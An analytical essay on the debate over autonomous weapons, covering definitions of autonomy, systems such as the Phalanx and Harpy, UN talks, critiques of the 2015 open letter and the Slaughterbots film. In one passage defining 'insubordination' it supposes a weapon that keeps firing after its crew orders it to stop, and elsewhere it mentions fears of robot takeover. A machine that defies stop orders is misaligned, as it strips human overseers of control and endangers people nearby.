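# Speculation about full autonomy in the debate on autonomous weapons, and the systems already in use

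## What an autonomous weapon is, and what the dispute is about

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some of these weapons are decades old. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without anyone approving the shot, and Israel has sold several countries a small expendable aircraft that hunts for radar stations. Others exist only as proposals or in films. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and campaigners, who call them "killer robots", want a treaty to ban or restrict them.

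Much of the argument is about what the law should permit, but people also disagree about whether the debate is focused on the right subject. Critics complain that discussions of "fully autonomous" weapons turn into discussions of superintelligence and robots that refuse orders. Others worry that everyone, including these critics, is overlooking weapons that armies already own. A third group thinks the weapons to discuss now are the ones nobody has built yet, while there is still time to decide about them.

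### The stages of an attack

Take a fighter pilot attacking aircraft too far away to see. Paul Scharre, who helped shape US policy on autonomous weapons while working at the Pentagon, described this case in a 2014 article for the website *Just Security*. It breaks down into four steps:

- **Detect.** The radar picks up objects in the sky.
- **Identify.** A computer marks some of them as possible targets. The pilot has no picture of them, and works from altitude, airspeed, friend-or-foe signals and a general sense of the situation.
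- **Select.** The pilot decides that this aircraft, or this group of aircraft, is the one to attack.
- **Engage.** The pilot fires, and the missile steers itself to the target.

Pilots fire some missiles without giving them data on any particular target. These missiles fly to a set point, switch on a seeker and home in on whatever it detects that fits their parameters. The pilot has to place the shot so that only the intended aircraft are in the seeker's field of view when it switches on.

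Machines carry out most of this attack, and the pilot cannot call the missile back. But a person chose the target, so Scharre classes it as an attack with a human *in the loop*, meaning that the machine does its part and then waits for a human decision. If the computer chose the aircraft and fired while the pilot supervised and could cancel the attack, the pilot would be *on the loop*. If the pilot had no way to intervene, the pilot would be *out of the loop*.

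A person on the loop may not be able to prevent a mistaken shot. The American Aegis (on ships) and Patriot (on land) air-defence systems have modes in which a person approves each shot, and wartime modes in which the system fires at any incoming threat that meets its parameters unless someone stops it. The crew can shut the system down, but Scharre points out that they may not know anything is wrong until it has fired at the wrong target. Some armoured vehicles carry launchers that destroy incoming rockets in flight, which happens too quickly for anyone to approve the shot.

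The three terms also have to be applied to a specific task. The pilot is out of the loop for steering the missile but in the loop for choosing its target. Scharre says that calling a machine "autonomous" is meaningless without naming the task. A mine and a toaster both run unattended on a simple switch, but their tasks carry very different risks. For weapons, the tasks that matter most are selecting a target and using force against it, often called the *critical functions*. The Pentagon, Human Rights Watch, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the UN's investigator on unlawful killings have all singled them out.

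### Automatic and autonomous

People also use "autonomous" to describe how sophisticated a machine is, which is a separate matter. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) sets out the usual scale. An *automatic* device gives a simple mechanical response, as a tripwire or an old thermostat does. An *automated* one follows more elaborate rules. Some writers keep *autonomous* for machines that learn or direct themselves, so that nobody could predict their behaviour from the code alone. Others keep it for things with intelligence and free will, but Scharre and Horowitz think such definitions "hardly add clarity".

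This scale has no sharp boundaries, and you can't tell from a machine's place on it who is in charge. A thermostat runs all day without supervision, while a very sophisticated machine might do nothing until a person gives permission. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about a ship's gun, yet one may call it autonomous because nobody approves its shots and the other may call it automated because it follows fixed rules.

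### The US definition

Most of this debate refers back to the definition in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It covers any weapon that, once someone has switched it on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The original 2012 directive had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the January 2023 revision dropped the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference to the meaning.

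This is a *functional definition*, based on what the weapon does, regardless of its intelligence. Sari (2026), an international lawyer's survey of the field, finds that most definitions are functional too. The American definition includes weapons with a human on the loop, which it calls "operator-supervised". It distinguishes autonomous weapons from *semi-autonomous* ones, which engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a weapon sent to look for tanks of a given model selects its targets itself.

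The directive permits autonomous weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", testing and, for some autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding. A former Pentagon official whose office worked on the 2023 revision recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the department believed the 2012 version banned such weapons, while advocacy groups outside seemed to think the department had a stockpile of killer robots.

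The text may change soon. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Commentators writing that summer still used the 2023 wording. Some analysts want to broaden the definition. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that it should cover the software that assigns targets to a whole force of drones, as well as the drones.

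### Three weapons to test definitions on

A soldier buries a landmine, arms it and leaves. The common type explodes when someone steps on its pressure plate or walks into its tripwire. It cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer, and it stays dangerous until it goes off, fails or is cleared.

The **Phalanx** is a ship's last defence against incoming missiles. It is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun on a mount that carries its own radars. One radar searches the sky. When it finds an object, a computer works out the object's speed and course and whether it is heading for the ship. If the results fall within preset limits, a second radar tracks the object and the gun opens fire, at 3,000 rounds a minute or more. The radar follows both the bullets and the target, and the computer corrects the aim to close the gap between them. The crew can decide when to fire or leave the gun in automatic mode,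 watching it and stopping it if necessary.

The Harpy is an Israeli *loitering munition*, an aircraft with a warhead that waits over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. The crew send it towards a place where they believe there are enemy radars, but they do not know which radars it will attack. When its seeker picks up a radar signal that meets its programmed criteria, it dives into the source. It cannot land and be used again. Scharre listed Turkey, South Korea, India and China as buyers.

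Scharre notes that the Harpy's seeker may work just like the one in an ordinary anti-radar missile. The Harpy stays up longer and probably searches a wider area, but for him the key difference is how people use the two weapons, since whoever fires the ordinary missile has a particular radar in mind. He makes the same point about an American bomb that scatters small heat-seeking charges over a column of vehicles. The bomb is semi-autonomous when the pilot drops it on a column he or she has found, but it would be selecting its own targets if the pilot dropped it blindly into an area where there might be vehicles.

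| Weapon | Complexity | Human's place once it is active | Under the US directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landmine | Automatic | Out of the loop | Excluded by name |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Automated | On the loop | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
| Harpy | Automated | Out of the loop | Would count as autonomous |

Read literally, the functional definition seems to include landmines, since an armed mine attacks without further human intervention. The Pentagon's directive explicitly excludes them. Scharre thinks there is good reason to set them aside, because a mine is so simple that its behaviour is predictable, and a person decided exactly where to put it. A mine also arguably doesn't "select" anything, since the Pentagon defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, and a pressure plate only registers weight.

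Neither defence works as well for the encapsulated torpedo mine, which sits under the sea until a ship passes and then releases a torpedo that tracks a nearby target. Scharre counted at least two kinds of lethal weapon that selected their own targets with no human in or on the loop, including this mine and the Harpy. Russia and China had mines of this kind in service when he wrote.

### Where states discuss them

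The main forum for the dispute is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It had 128 member states in March 2025. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

Informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons ran from 2014 to 2016. A formal group of governmental experts then took over, and in September 2026 it agreed on elements of a possible instrument without settling the instrument's legal status. Many states and campaigners in these talks ask for *meaningful human control*, meaning that a person should have enough information, time and power to decide on an attack, and not merely press a button. In 2014, Scharre worried that some versions of this demand were so strict that ordinary homing missiles, to which nobody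 objected, would fail to meet them.

### The three claims in dispute

Two other terms often come up in the debate. The *singularity* is a supposed point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and keeps improving itself beyond human control. *Insubordination* means a machine acting against the orders or limits set by its commanders. A Phalanx that fired on a friendly aircraft because a radar fault made the aircraft look like a missile would be malfunctioning. It would be insubordinate if the crew ordered it to stop and it kept firing, even though it had received the order and nothing was broken.

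Critics of the debate make three claims, often in one breath:

1. The debate drifts into science fiction, meaning the singularity and insubordinate robots.
2. "Full autonomy" is a notion that nobody has defined and that weapons may never reach.
3. All this leaves the systems already in use unexamined.

The first two make up the *speculation objection*, and the last is the *neglect objection*. Someone could accept any one of the three and reject the other two, although they sound like a single argument.

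Scharre's 2014 article comes close to making only the neglect objection. He found the discussion at the first CCW meeting "robust, serious, and thoughtful" and did not complain about science fiction. He regretted the lack of an agreed definition of autonomous weapons, but he took "fully autonomous" to mean that the human is out of the loop, and he could name weapons that fitted this description. He still thought that much of the discussion took place without enough understanding of how militaries already use autonomy.

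Michael Horowitz, Scharre's co-author in 2015, has more recently made only the complaint about definitions. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he criticises the AI company Anthropic for using the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because, he says, nobody knows what it means. But he calls the company's position, that large language models are not suited to the job, "very reasonable". That position concerns existing technology rather than the singularity, and it does not show whether anyone has studied the Phalanx. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

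A naval officer who is tired of hearing about the Terminator might still think that full autonomy has a clear meaning, that the Harpy is fully autonomous, and that engineers and lawyers have studied such weapons at length.

The three claims are hard to keep apart in practice because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Scharre and Horowitz found that at least 30 countries had defensive systems that can fire under human supervision alone. In the same paper, they wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist today", and that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons would almost certainly be wrong, because it would miss what greater autonomy might change. Under the Pentagon's definition, those countries already had autonomous weapons. JURIST's legal commentary *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) applies that definition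 to current hardware and concludes that such weapons are already in the field. Its example is the Bullfrog, a system selected by the US Marine Corps in July 2026 that tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them.

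## The case that the debate has drifted into science fiction

Complaints about science fiction are about as old as the UN talks. In July 2014, two months after the first expert meeting in Geneva, the American op-ed *In defense of killer robots* (Hot Air, 2014) complained of "far too much 'Terminator' sci-fi coloring the debate". That remark is hard to test because it doesn't refer to anything a campaigner wrote. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), two researchers in France and a philosopher at the University of Delaware, were more specific. In *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, they numbered the lines of a famous open letter from AI researchers and examined it claim by claim.

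### The 2015 open letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) is only four paragraphs long. The institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, announced it that July at a leading AI conference in Buenos Aires. The idea came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). Ganascia and colleagues criticize the letter for not distinguishing its authors from its signatories.

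The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons defined them by function, as weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention". Its example was armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet pre-defined criteria. It excluded cruise missiles, and drones whose pilots make all the targeting decisions. The letter described deployment as feasible, "practically if not legally", within years rather than decades, and repeated a description of these weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms.

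Most of the rest is about an arms race. If one major power pushed ahead, the authors argued, others would almost certainly follow. The weapons need no rare materials, so they would become cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and terrorists and dictators would soon have them too. The authors asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". An early tally circulated by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) listed 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other signatories. The institute's page now shows 34,378 signatures.

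### The objection in five claims

Ganascia and colleagues write that they share the unease behind the letter, but they argue that the science doesn't support the letter's conclusion. Two other French critics had already attacked the wider debate. Jeangène Vilmer, who was then teaching the ethics and law of war at Sciences Po in Paris, diagnosed a "Terminator syndrome" in *Terminator Ethics* (2014). In his preface to a 2015 collection of essays, Didier Danet of the Saint-Cyr military academy denied that there was any hurry (online as Theatrum Belli's *Drones et « killer robots »*).

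None of these critics makes the whole case alone. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Campaigners ask people to fear a machine that means to kill, and no such machine exists.
2. The weapons they want to ban don't exist either, so nobody can judge them.
3. Such weapons are not coming soon.
4. They would do little that today's weapons can't do.
5. A ban now would therefore be premature or pointless.

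### The slogan and the definition

Ganascia and colleagues argue that the phrase "killer robot" suggests a robot that intends to kill and is even conscious of that intention. They point out that nobody speaks of a "killer missile" when a missile kills someone. They think the phrase hinders ethical discussion and is meant to manipulate the public.

The objection to the phrase "killer robots" has some merit, but the phrase came from journalists and campaigners and appears nowhere in the letter. The letter defines these weapons by what they do, and a Harpy meets that definition without intending anything. The Conversation's *Open letter we must stop killer robots before they are built* introduced "killer robots" as the colloquial name for these weapons, and a few lines later mentioned Steve Wozniak's idea that robots might take over the world and keep people as pets.

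The charge of imputed intention holds for the slogan but not for the definition. It also misdescribes most of the opposition. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* acknowledged some "fringe elements", but reported that most critics of these weapons want a person to make the decision to kill and do not fear a robot uprising.

### Judging weapons that do not exist

Jeangène Vilmer's main complaint is that the debate lacks evidence. He argues that people are being asked to judge the legality of weapons that don't exist and whose development nobody can foresee, and that speakers slide between what exists and what they imagine. Supporters predict that the machines will follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, opponents predict the reverse, and neither side can prove anything. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, reached a similar conclusion on the blog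 Duck of Minerva. She wrote that both camps have "more speculation than facts on their side", and that many of their claims can't be tested for lack of data.

This counts against the weapons' defenders as much as against the campaigners. Jeangène Vilmer makes forecasts too. He expects armies to have very little use for autonomous weapons in cities, because they would lose the population's support if they killed civilians. He has some evidence, but only from one cautious government in one war. The British defence minister had asked for a version of the Brimstone missile that let a human choose the target, to suit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

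Whether the weapons "do not exist" depends on the definition. In the English version of his article, *Terminator Ethics* (2015), Jeangène Vilmer puts the Phalanx gun in the same class as a vending machine, since both carry out a set action after a set signal. Under the Pentagon's definition, the same gun is an autonomous weapon and has existed for decades. The letter also opens with a definition that the Harpy already met, but then predicts that such weapons will be feasible within years. The definition was presumably meant for weapons closer to the letter's quadcopter, which hunts people, but it isn't limited to them.

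Ganascia and colleagues make a more precise complaint about that quadcopter. It attacks people who meet "pre-defined criteria", but the criteria are never specified, and the technical difficulty depends on them. "Target is moving" requires no AI, whereas "target looks like this sketch and attempts to hide" would be very hard to apply. Ganascia and colleagues argue that without the criteria, the example belongs in the tabloid press.

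The omission is real and makes the forecast hard to check. But the critics' own easy case supports the letter's forecast. If a drone can attack whatever moves without any AI, someone could build a crude version of the weapon immediately, and it would be far more dangerous to bystanders than the sophisticated one.

### How soon

Danet wrote that the robots then in use on battlefields were remote-controlled and descended from machines of the Second World War. He expected remote-controlled robots to be the only kind that raised practical questions for a good while yet. He thought a rushed decision would only add to the rules that nobody follows. This may have been a fair description of ground robots and drones, but it leaves out the Phalanx and the Harpy, which are not remote-controlled.

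Ganascia and colleagues doubted the letter's timetable on technical grounds. How would a machine tell enemies from friends in a war where fighters wear no uniform? If people can't tell from photographs which children are child soldiers and which are playing at war, they argue, a machine won't learn to do it from the same photographs. They had similar doubts about recognising a particular face, a uniform or a person carrying a gun, and concluded that it would be "impossible to build a training set". (They also argue that nobody can easily turn the laws of war into mathematics, which bears on whether full autonomy is possible at all.)

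The point about child soldiers is a good one, because more computing power can't extract information that the picture doesn't contain. But the list is uneven. Uniforms and rifles are often easy to see, so people could label pictures of them to train a machine.

The bigger weakness in the argument is that the letter called such weapons feasible "practically if not legally". A weapon that can't distinguish a fighter from a civilian can still fly, find someone and kill them. Using it in a crowded street would be illegal but still feasible. Ganascia and colleagues mostly show that *lawful* weapons of this kind were a long way off.

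In 2026 their doubt about the timetable looks mistaken. *Kherson Killer Robots Versus the Four Human Safari Defenses*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, describes a Ukrainian system that leaves a drone's last 500 metres to AI and a Russian drone, the V2U, that no longer needs an operator to fly it into range. But neither example resolves their question about telling fighters from civilians.

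### What would be new

Ganascia and colleagues also argue that autonomy doesn't add firepower to a weapon, and that nobody has shown it adds precision. They suggest that it mostly adds distance between the soldier and the target, as the bow, the musket, the bomber and the drone did. If so, the comparison with gunpowder and nuclear weapons is wrong. They also doubt that autonomous weapons would be "ideal" for killing a particular ethnic group, partly because people who wage dirty wars may not care much about being selective.

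Earlier in the same article, however, they describe a change that goes beyond greater range. For centuries a soldier aimed at a target and then fired. With an autonomous weapon, someone writes a rule in advance, and whatever fits the rule becomes the target. Scharre saw the same difference between the Harpy and an ordinary anti-radar missile. It seems a substantial change, whatever one thinks of the comparison with gunpowder.

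Ganascia and colleagues also find a contradiction in the letter, asking how weapons that only major powers can afford to develop could become as cheap as Kalashnikovs. Nuclear weapons started an arms race but stayed in the hands of a few countries. But they weaken this argument themselves by noting that commercial technology companies are now ahead of military industry, and that some weapons might be easy to copy once a major power has done the pioneering work. Such weapons could be expensive to develop and still cheap to copy.

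Ganascia and colleagues are more convincing on the history. The letter said that most chemists and biologists have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons. Ganascia and colleagues reply that German and French chemists developed many of the gases used in the First World War, and that the ban grew out of public horror at their use. Many distinguished physicists also worked on nuclear weapons. This history undermines the letter's flattering picture of scientists. It does less to weaken the case for acting early, since the letter was meant to bring about a treaty without waiting for mass casualties.

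### Banning a weapon in advance

Ganascia and colleagues call the proposed ban "somewhat irrelevant" because they believe one is already in place. They write that the US Defense Department decided in 2012 on a ten-year moratorium on developing and using autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. They cite Directive 3000.09, which imposed no such moratorium. A moratorium on semi-autonomous weapons would have covered the homing missiles that American pilots routinely carry. The mistake was common, but it matters here because "There is a ban" makes up half of the sentence in which they assure readers that states are not racing to deploy these weapons.

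Jeangène Vilmer argues against a ban on different grounds. Campaigners compare their cause with the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. By then, he says, mines had a record of killing civilians, which showed that they broke the legal rule to distinguish civilians from fighters. Autonomous weapons have no record. He thinks any attempt to base a ban on an unproven risk from weapons that don't exist is bound to fail. Yet he himself mentions an exception, the preventive ban on blinding laser weapons that states agreed to in 1995.

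Ganascia and colleagues raise the possibility that the ban could rest on precaution instead, on the idea that a catastrophe is worth preventing even if it is unlikely. They answer with a passage from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's 2009 book *Moral Machines*. Wallach and Allen wrote that few people would give up fifty years of progress in computing because of 1950s fears of a robot takeover, and they saw no grounds for stopping research on AI. But the letter called for a ban on one class of weapon, not a halt to AI research, and said that AI could make battlefields safer for civilians in other ways.

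Jeangène Vilmer has a better answer. He says precaution can support either side, because if these machines would harm fewer civilians than soldiers do, refusing to develop them would also lead to deaths. That is a serious objection to a total ban, and also a reason to find out which prediction is right. His own article suggests testing this by showing a system videos of people, having it identify what they are doing and comparing its answers with those of humans.

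### The argument over *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute released a short film, *Slaughterbots*, and screened it at that month's CCW meeting in Geneva. In the film, a company executive shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies to the person's forehead and sets off a small explosive charge. He says a $25 million order would be enough to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder members of Congress and student activists. Russell appears at the end to say that this is "more than just speculation", because it only combines and shrinks existing technologies.

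Russell had wanted to replace the Terminator image with something more realistic. He succeeded in one respect, because the film's villains are the people who launch the drones, and no machine disobeys anyone. In an interview reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Russell recalled that Russia's ambassador still dismissed the film in Geneva as "just science fiction" that nobody need worry about for 25 or 30 years.

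Scharre made the same charge more carefully that December in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He called the film "very much science fiction" in the article's opening, which his think tank, CNAS, posted as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He thought the film was effective propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban. But he accepted that the underlying technology exists. A Swiss government drone centre later tested one part of it by firing a three-gram charge at a model head, and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive.

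What Scharre found fictional was the behaviour of governments and terrorists. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), he listed four assumptions behind the film:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

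He judged these "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and catch small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the drones in the film. He also thought it was too late to prevent terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, with or without a treaty.

Russell and three colleagues from the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, replied in January 2018. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes their reply at length. They mainly argue that autonomous weapons are "potentially scalable weapons of mass destruction", because a few people can launch as many as they can get if no one has to supervise each one. This also answers Ganascia and colleagues on firepower, since autonomy removes the need for a pilot for every drone, even though it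 doesn't make any single charge more powerful.

They then disputed Scharre's assumptions one by one. On mass production, they pointed to the Switchblade, an American anti-personnel drone with a 0.6-metre wingspan that was already coming off production lines and had a launcher that could fire several. It still needed a radio link to its operator, but the Pentagon had a programme to let drones work with only intermittent contact. In 2016 three American fighter jets had released 103 small Perdix drones, which flew as a coordinated swarm. The Perdix were unarmed, and the four could say only that it was hard to see why anyone would need so many for reconnaissance.

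On defences, they recalled the German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941. The British had every reason to find countermeasures, but after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties, their countermeasures were at most 1.5 per cent effective, less than at the start. On terrorists, they estimated that Islamic State's 2015 budget, about $2 billion, would probably buy millions of such weapons on a black market.

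The argument about numbers is sound but incomplete, because someone still has to make, transport and launch all those drones. The figure for Islamic State is generous, since $2 billion buys two million drones only if they cost $1,000 each and the group spends money on nothing else. The wartime comparison shows that wanting a defence is not enough to get one, but it is weak evidence on whether netting stops a hand-sized drone. Kherson, a Ukrainian city under drone attack, has since hung nets over more than 23 kilometres of its streets, according to flyingpenguin. That supports Scharre's view that simple barriers are worth having, and gives an idea of how much netting a city would need.

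Scharre opened the last piece in the exchange, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), by noting that several non-state groups had launched mass drone attacks in the previous few weeks. In a passage posted by CNAS (2018), he wrote that people can agree on what is technologically feasible and still disagree about how it will play out, and that these disagreements have as much to do with politics and institutions as with engineering. This seems right, and it makes "science fiction" a misleading name for his own objection, because he and Russell both thought people could build the machine and disagreed about what governments and terrorists would do with it.

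### What to discuss instead

People who agree that the debate is too speculative disagree about what it should cover instead. Jeangène Vilmer wants existing weapons kept out of it. He accuses campaigners of using fiction to include them. He says the phrase "killer robots" is useful to campaigners because it can cover mines, missiles and above all armed drones, which a human pilot controls from a distance. The public then confuses those drones with the evil robots of films, which he calls "Terminator syndrome" and describes as misinformation.

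His best example is PAX, a Dutch peace group. It cited a survey by Carpenter in which most Americans opposed "totally" autonomous lethal robots, but left out the word "totally". The omission was careless at best, though it stretched the finding to less autonomous robots, not to piloted drones. The accusation doesn't fit the 2015 letter, which explicitly excluded remotely piloted drones.

Danet too treats drones and killer robots as separate subjects, and he wants the debate to centre on the current use of drones, particularly the American policy of targeted killing. He sees that policy as more of a problem today than the drone and its missile, and wrote that banning armed drones would change only the means of carrying it out. In an essay in the same collection, Jeangène Vilmer argued that a single legal approach to remote-controlled and autonomous machines would run into trouble in the courts.

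Ganascia and colleagues would rather study which of a weapon's functions are automated, and how operators and software share control during a mission. This approach would cover many weapons already in use. They describe some that compare radar signals or images with a library of known targets. These weapons can recognise a tank or a radar but can't assess whether civilians are beside it.

De Ganay and Gouttefarde (2020), two members of the French parliament, wrote in *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* that no army wants "Rambo ou Terminator" in its ranks. They expected weapons to become steadily more autonomous, and they worried that the argument over killer robots would hinder French work on military AI and leave the country behind, as had happened with drones. They called the killer robot a fantasy partly to protect programmes already under way.

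Of all these positions, Jeangène Vilmer's leaves the least to discuss. He sets aside future weapons because nobody can judge them, and he wants a definition narrow enough to exclude today's missiles, armed drones and missile defences. He does leave open the question of how much human control a partly autonomous weapon needs, and he tells governments they have no reason to fear discussing it. But anyone answering that question would have to start with weapons like the Phalanx, which his definition is meant to exclude.

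## Whether "full autonomy" means anything, and whether it can be reached

A definition of a "fully autonomous" weapon has existed since November 2012, though critics often say that nobody has defined the term. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied it to robots that select targets and use force without any human input, and to robots that nominally have a human supervisor, if the supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. The following April, Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) compared this definition with the Pentagon's terms, which don't quite match it. The Phalanx gun in automatic mode is autonomous in the Pentagon's terms, but under Human Rights Watch's definition it would be fully autonomous only if the sailor watching it had no real chance to intervene.

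So "full autonomy" does have a meaning, but other people use the phrase to mean other things, and some of them switch meanings in the middle of an argument.

### Four meanings of the phrase

People use "fully autonomous" for at least four kinds of weapon:

- a weapon that selects and attacks targets with nobody intervening after activation, which is close to what Human Rights Watch and Scharre mean
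- a weapon that owes nothing to people at any stage, including its design and programming
- a weapon that sets its own rules or goals
- a weapon that nobody can stop once it has started

Scharre separates three things that people call autonomy: how the human and the machine share control, how sophisticated the machine is, and which task it performs alone. "Full autonomy" can mean that nobody intervenes or that nobody could, and both meanings concern control. It can also mean that the machine sets its own rules, which concerns its sophistication. A fourth meaning, freedom from human designers, fits none of Scharre's categories, because they all describe a machine in operation, after its designers have finished. As with the loop terms, each meaning applies only to a specified task.

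A weapon can fit one meaning of "full autonomy" without fitting another. A pilot often can't recall a homing missile, but the pilot chose its target. The Phalanx can fire without anyone's approval, but its crew can switch it off.

One government has defined autonomous weapons as ones that nobody can terminate. Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), call this absurd because it suggests an AI that has gone rogue. But an ordinary weapon may also be impossible to stop. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, mentions torpedoes that become autonomous when the operator cuts their guidance wire. Such a torpedo carries on because no order can reach it.

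### The "false problem"

Jeangène Vilmer calls the fully autonomous weapon a "false problem" in *Terminator Ethics*. He points out that definitions of autonomous weapons include the words "once activated" because people always design, program and deploy the weapon before it is activated. Every present or future weapon therefore depends on some human intervention, he argues, and "fully" is an exaggeration. The word would be justified only if programming became automatic and machines designed other machines, which he regards as the plot of a science-fiction film.

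He also blames governments and manufacturers for the exaggeration. Britain's defence ministry presented its experimental combat drone, Taranis, as fully autonomous. The Royal Air Force and BAE Systems did the same with the Brimstone missile, although people set its targeting parameters and choose the area it searches. He says that the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry gun on the border between North and South Korea, is reputed to be autonomous but has an automatic firing control that people can disengage.

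The article on The Cove makes a similar argument in defence of autonomous weapons. It calls "out of the loop" "frankly a bad definition", because even a landmine has a designer who decided how much weight would set it off and a soldier who decided where to bury it. It proposes "human starts the loop" instead.

Both are right that people design and deploy every weapon. But this makes "fully autonomous" an empty phrase only if "fully" has to mean "at every stage", and people don't normally use such words that way. They call a car "driverless" even though engineers designed it. If design counted as intervention, no machine would run without intervention, and the phrase couldn't distinguish a Harpy from a rifle.

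There is also a practical reason to treat design and approval differently. A designer writes a rule without seeing the targets it will pick out. The crew who launch a Harpy don't know which radars it will attack. Someone who has to approve a particular strike might notice that the radar is next to a hospital, which the designer could not have known.

Jeangène Vilmer relies on this difference himself. He complains that nobody had established that Taranis could choose its targets and strike without human intervention or supervision. That is a question of fact about one aircraft, and it makes sense only if a weapon designed by humans could do this.

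The Cove's article draws a useful conclusion from the point about design: if an attack happens too fast for anyone to intervene, the human decisions that matter are the ones people make beforehand. Crews of ships with the Aegis air-defence system already work out its settings before they deploy, and the crowded Persian Gulf requires different settings than the open Pacific. This is a good reason to study how crews choose those settings, but it doesn't show that their choices give them enough control, since someone who buries a landmine also makes their decisions before the attack.

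### Soldiers are not fully autonomous either

The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US defence secretary independent advice, made another version of the argument in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The report appeared four months before the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and dealt with all kinds of unmanned vehicles, armed or not. The board thought the armed forces were using too little autonomy, partly because the word made some commanders think of computers taking uncontrolled action. It assured them that people supervise every autonomous system at some level, and that no system is fully autonomous, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers, sailors, airmen or Marines".

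The board based this on the work of Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, who held that what a program can do depends on the information it has, the time it has to compute and the limits of its algorithms. The board concluded from this that the designers of an unmanned vehicle fix how independent it is. That seems right about the algorithms but not about the information, which comes from sensors in the field. The Harpy's designers had no control over which radars would be switched on during a flight, although they decided which signals it would attack.

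The comparison with soldiers is also weaker than the board intended. Soldiers aren't fully autonomous in the sense that they follow orders and answer to a commander. But a soldier on patrol can see someone with a rifle, decide that this is an enemy and shoot without asking permission. Most people worried about autonomous weapons would say that a weapon able to do this is what they had in mind.

The Defense Science Board objected to the many Pentagon studies that had divided autonomy into levels and treated them as a development plan, with each level more advanced than the last. It found that these schemes had produced brittle designs and wasted time and money. A vehicle carries out many functions at once during a mission, and people and computers can divide the work of each one differently. A drone might fly its route unaided while its pilot decides what to attack, so it has no single level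 of autonomy. The board recommended that the Pentagon stop debating levels and instead consider which decisions to give to the computer at each stage of a mission.

This counts against calling a whole vehicle "fully autonomous", but not against saying that a weapon selects and attacks targets without intervention, because that description specifies which functions are autonomous. The Pentagon's November directive used a definition of this kind.

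Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), took the board's report as their starting point. Three of the four worked at a Florida institute that studies how people and machines work together. They argue that "autonomy" runs together two properties. *Self-sufficiency* is the ability to manage a task without help, and *self-directedness* is freedom from outside control. A machine can have a lot of one and little of the other:

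| | Little freedom | Much freedom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Little ability** | The machine is a burden to its operators | People trust it too much |
| **Much ability** | People make too little use of it | It may work well, but people may not understand what it is doing |

Their example of using too little of a machine's autonomy is NASA's early Mars rovers, which could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. A failure would have been so costly that a large team of engineers managed them closely.

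Bradshaw and colleagues reject the idea of a fully autonomous machine because no machine or person is competent in every situation, and even a very simple machine looks autonomous if its task is narrow enough. A household thermostat runs well unattended, but it isn't built to measure the outdoor temperature in Antarctica. Software may work well in the conditions its designers planned for and then fail badly when those conditions change. Bradshaw and colleagues describe full autonomy as "complete independence and self-sufficiency", and judge it "barely possible" and not always desirable. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) later warned military buyers against similar beliefs, including that automation needs fewer people and less training.

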